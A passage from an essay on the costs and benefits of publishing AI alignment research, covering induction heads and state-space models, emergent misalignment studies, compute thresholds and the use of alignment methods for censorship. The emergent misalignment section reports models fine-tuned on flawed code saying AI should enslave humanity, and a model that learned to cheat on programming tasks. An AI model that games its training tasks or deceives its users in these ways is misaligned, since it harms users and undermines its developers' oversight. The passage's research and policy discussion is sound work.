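Earlier state-space models had trouble remembering particular items and comparing them with later ones. The designers added a part for each job, and the resulting model, H3, did almost as well as attention on both tests. It also did better than the earlier models on real language.

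Interpretability therefore contributed to a new architecture, but probably not very much. *Revisiting associative recall* credits Olsson and colleagues with the associative recall test, while *Hungry Hungry Hippos* cites older work for it. The designers could have used that test without the interpretability research, and it would still have shown them a gap, though a smaller one.

H3 and its successors have not replaced the transformer either, although some companies have released models that combine the two approaches. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* describes experiments in which two changes account for 91 per cent of the gains in training efficiency, when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. The changes were the switch from an older kind of network to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and neither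 came from alignment research.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Both studies measure training efficiency, but state-space models are attractive mainly because they need less compute to run on long texts. The studies may therefore understate the value of H3 and its successors. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the discovery of induction heads brought powerful AI much closer.

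If Anthropic had kept the discovery private, somebody else would probably have made it before long, because induction heads form even in two-layer transformers, which a student can train. Withholding the discovery might have delayed H3 by some months. It would also have deprived interpretability researchers of one of their best early examples of a mechanism they could understand and look for in other models.

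A reviewer would have struggled to predict the side effect. Even one who considered the paper's likely successors, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, would have had to foresee that a description of how transformers work would become a test for competing architectures. In 2025 researchers were still using associative recall to try out new architectures with little compute.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to misbehave at one narrow task could make it misbehave in general. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice.

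The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected, while the original model gave none. The team called this emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, which seemed to depend on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user.

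The team released its data and code, and other researchers quickly built on them. By June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and they found the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, which many academics can afford to study. The same month, researchers at OpenAI identified patterns of activity inside a model that drove the behaviour, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of it.

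In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways too. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, much as in the earlier finding about the computer security class.

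Developers have since faced this problem in practice. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. A reward error in even one environment can make a model more misaligned, and some recently reported incidents involved faulty environments.

Betley and colleagues could have withheld their finding, but it probably would not have stayed secret for long. They discovered the effect by accident while studying something else, and OpenAI let its customers train GPT-4o on their own data, so anyone who did this with bad examples might have noticed the same thing. Withholding the finding would have prevented very little harm, because people who want a malicious model can train one directly, and the finding does not help anyone build a more capable one. But it would have made developers wait longer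 for an explanation and a remedy.

Much alignment research, like this study, finds a failure without offering a method for training better models. The case for publishing such work is usually strong, but authors often release too little for others to build on. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, only one met the standard for transparency and disclosure.

### Rivals who need the method too

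In the historical cases, people mostly withheld results from those who might use them to do harm. The most likely users of an alignment method are competing AI companies that mean no harm and need it for their own models. If one company keeps a method to itself, it can protect its own customers, as IBM did with DES. But it can't build the method into a rival's model without telling the rival how it works.

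This makes controlled access much less useful than it was for Microsoft's data on DNA screening, because the companies that need the method are the ones whose progress might be dangerous. A contract could limit them to using it to make models safer, but outsiders could hardly check whether they complied, because the same training often improves both safety and capability.

The AI company Anthropic already restricts safety information on these grounds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

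The arrangement was better than silence because METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't judge for themselves. The redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, whether or not that was their purpose.

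### Acceleration and the missing patch

If attackers exploit a software flaw, investigators can often find and count the victims. General acceleration is much harder to observe, because nobody can show that a particular paper made a model come out early. RLHF is one of the most closely argued cases, and estimates of the acceleration for ChatGPT still ranged from one week to sixteen. Most papers have had far less scrutiny, so a researcher deciding whether to publish has very little evidence to rely on.

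Some alignment researchers argue instead from the size of the field. Suppose that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that both groups are equally good. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about a tenth. If not publishing slowed their own work by half, safety would lose much more. This is a good argument against withholding everything, but it relies on averages. One exceptional method could do more for capabilities than hundreds of ordinary papers, so the argument doesn't settle whether to publish such a method.

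Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is right, and the timing and manner of the work matter for the harm as well as the benefit.

A software embargo can end when users have a fix, but no single fix will make advanced AI safe, because a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. A company that waited for the danger to pass before publishing an alignment method might therefore never publish it.

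As Kaplan describes it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These milestones might take the place of a fix, in that a company could release a withheld method when one was reached. Publishing would also be less risky while a limit was in force, because a rival could not use the method to train a model beyond it.

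This would work only if the limit covered the kind of improvement alignment methods bring. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also miss most of the effect of a method like RLHF, which developers apply after pretraining. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research.

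Greater capability may also make alignment easier. Kaplan published scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four models that Anthropic had put through the later stages of training at the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between. He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Anthropic sells more capable models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, capability gains from alignment research would do some good as well as harm, which would slightly weaken the case for withholding that research.

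### When ideas count for more than computing power

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities over the past few years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. If ideas matter this much, a leaked idea could considerably help even a competitor that can't afford the largest training runs.

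Kaplan's statement may not apply to every period or every company. The study that attributed most of the efficiency gains to two changes also found that those changes help much more in larger models, so some apparent algorithmic progress may depend on greater computing power. But that study covers only the first stage of training and stops at 2025, while Kaplan had Anthropic's figures for 2026.

Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, a company with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35 per cent as fast (0.1⁰·⁴⁵).

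An untested idea is worth much less to a competitor than a result already confirmed on a large model, because confirming it is the expensive part. An academic who suggests a new training method gives companies one more thing to try. If a leading AI company reports that the same method worked on its best model, competitors can skip many of the experiments. Papers from these companies therefore call for more caution before publication than most academic papers, but the companies also have the strongest commercial reasons to exaggerate the danger of publishing.

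Kaplan's disclosure may also weaken a plan for making publication safer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, describes a proposal under which researchers could publish algorithmic progress because inspectors would monitor every group of computers large enough to exploit it. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a leading model, inspectors would have to watch many more computers. A reply noted that Anthropic was speaking only of most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. The worry is still reasonable, since each gain in efficiency means inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts of computing power.

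Withholding the figures also had drawbacks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing them would hurt the company competitively, but thought they had become too important to keep secret (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). California and New York had used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in their AI safety laws, and a law that relies on that threshold alone can miss very capable models. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

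### Alignment methods in the hands of censors

Companies and governments can also misuse alignment methods deliberately. In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann show how this can happen at each stage of a model's development. A developer can remove facts from the training data, reward the model for giving approved opinions, or add hidden instructions and filters after training. Removing facts from the data takes the most money and skill but has the deepest effect, while hidden instructions cost almost nothing and are easy to change.

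China's internet regulator reportedly already requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 requests that the models must refuse. About half of those requests concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private companies can also shape their models' answers. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

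Ball and Hackemann still don't call for a halt to alignment research. They point to reported suicides linked to models with poor or missing safeguards, and warn that such models could help criminals and terrorists. They expect alignment to matter even more as AI systems act with less human supervision. Their remedies mostly involve openness. They want developers to disclose training methods, at least to independent auditors, and they want public tests that can detect political bias and missing information without the developer's help. They also want users to be able to choose among competing models.

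Withholding new alignment papers would do little to stop this kind of censorship. The easiest techniques need no new research, and a government can ban models it dislikes. Better methods may help censors somewhat, for example by making a model refuse forbidden topics more reliably. But outsiders who want to expose censorship need to know how it works, and they are less likely than a government or a large AI company to figure that out on their own.
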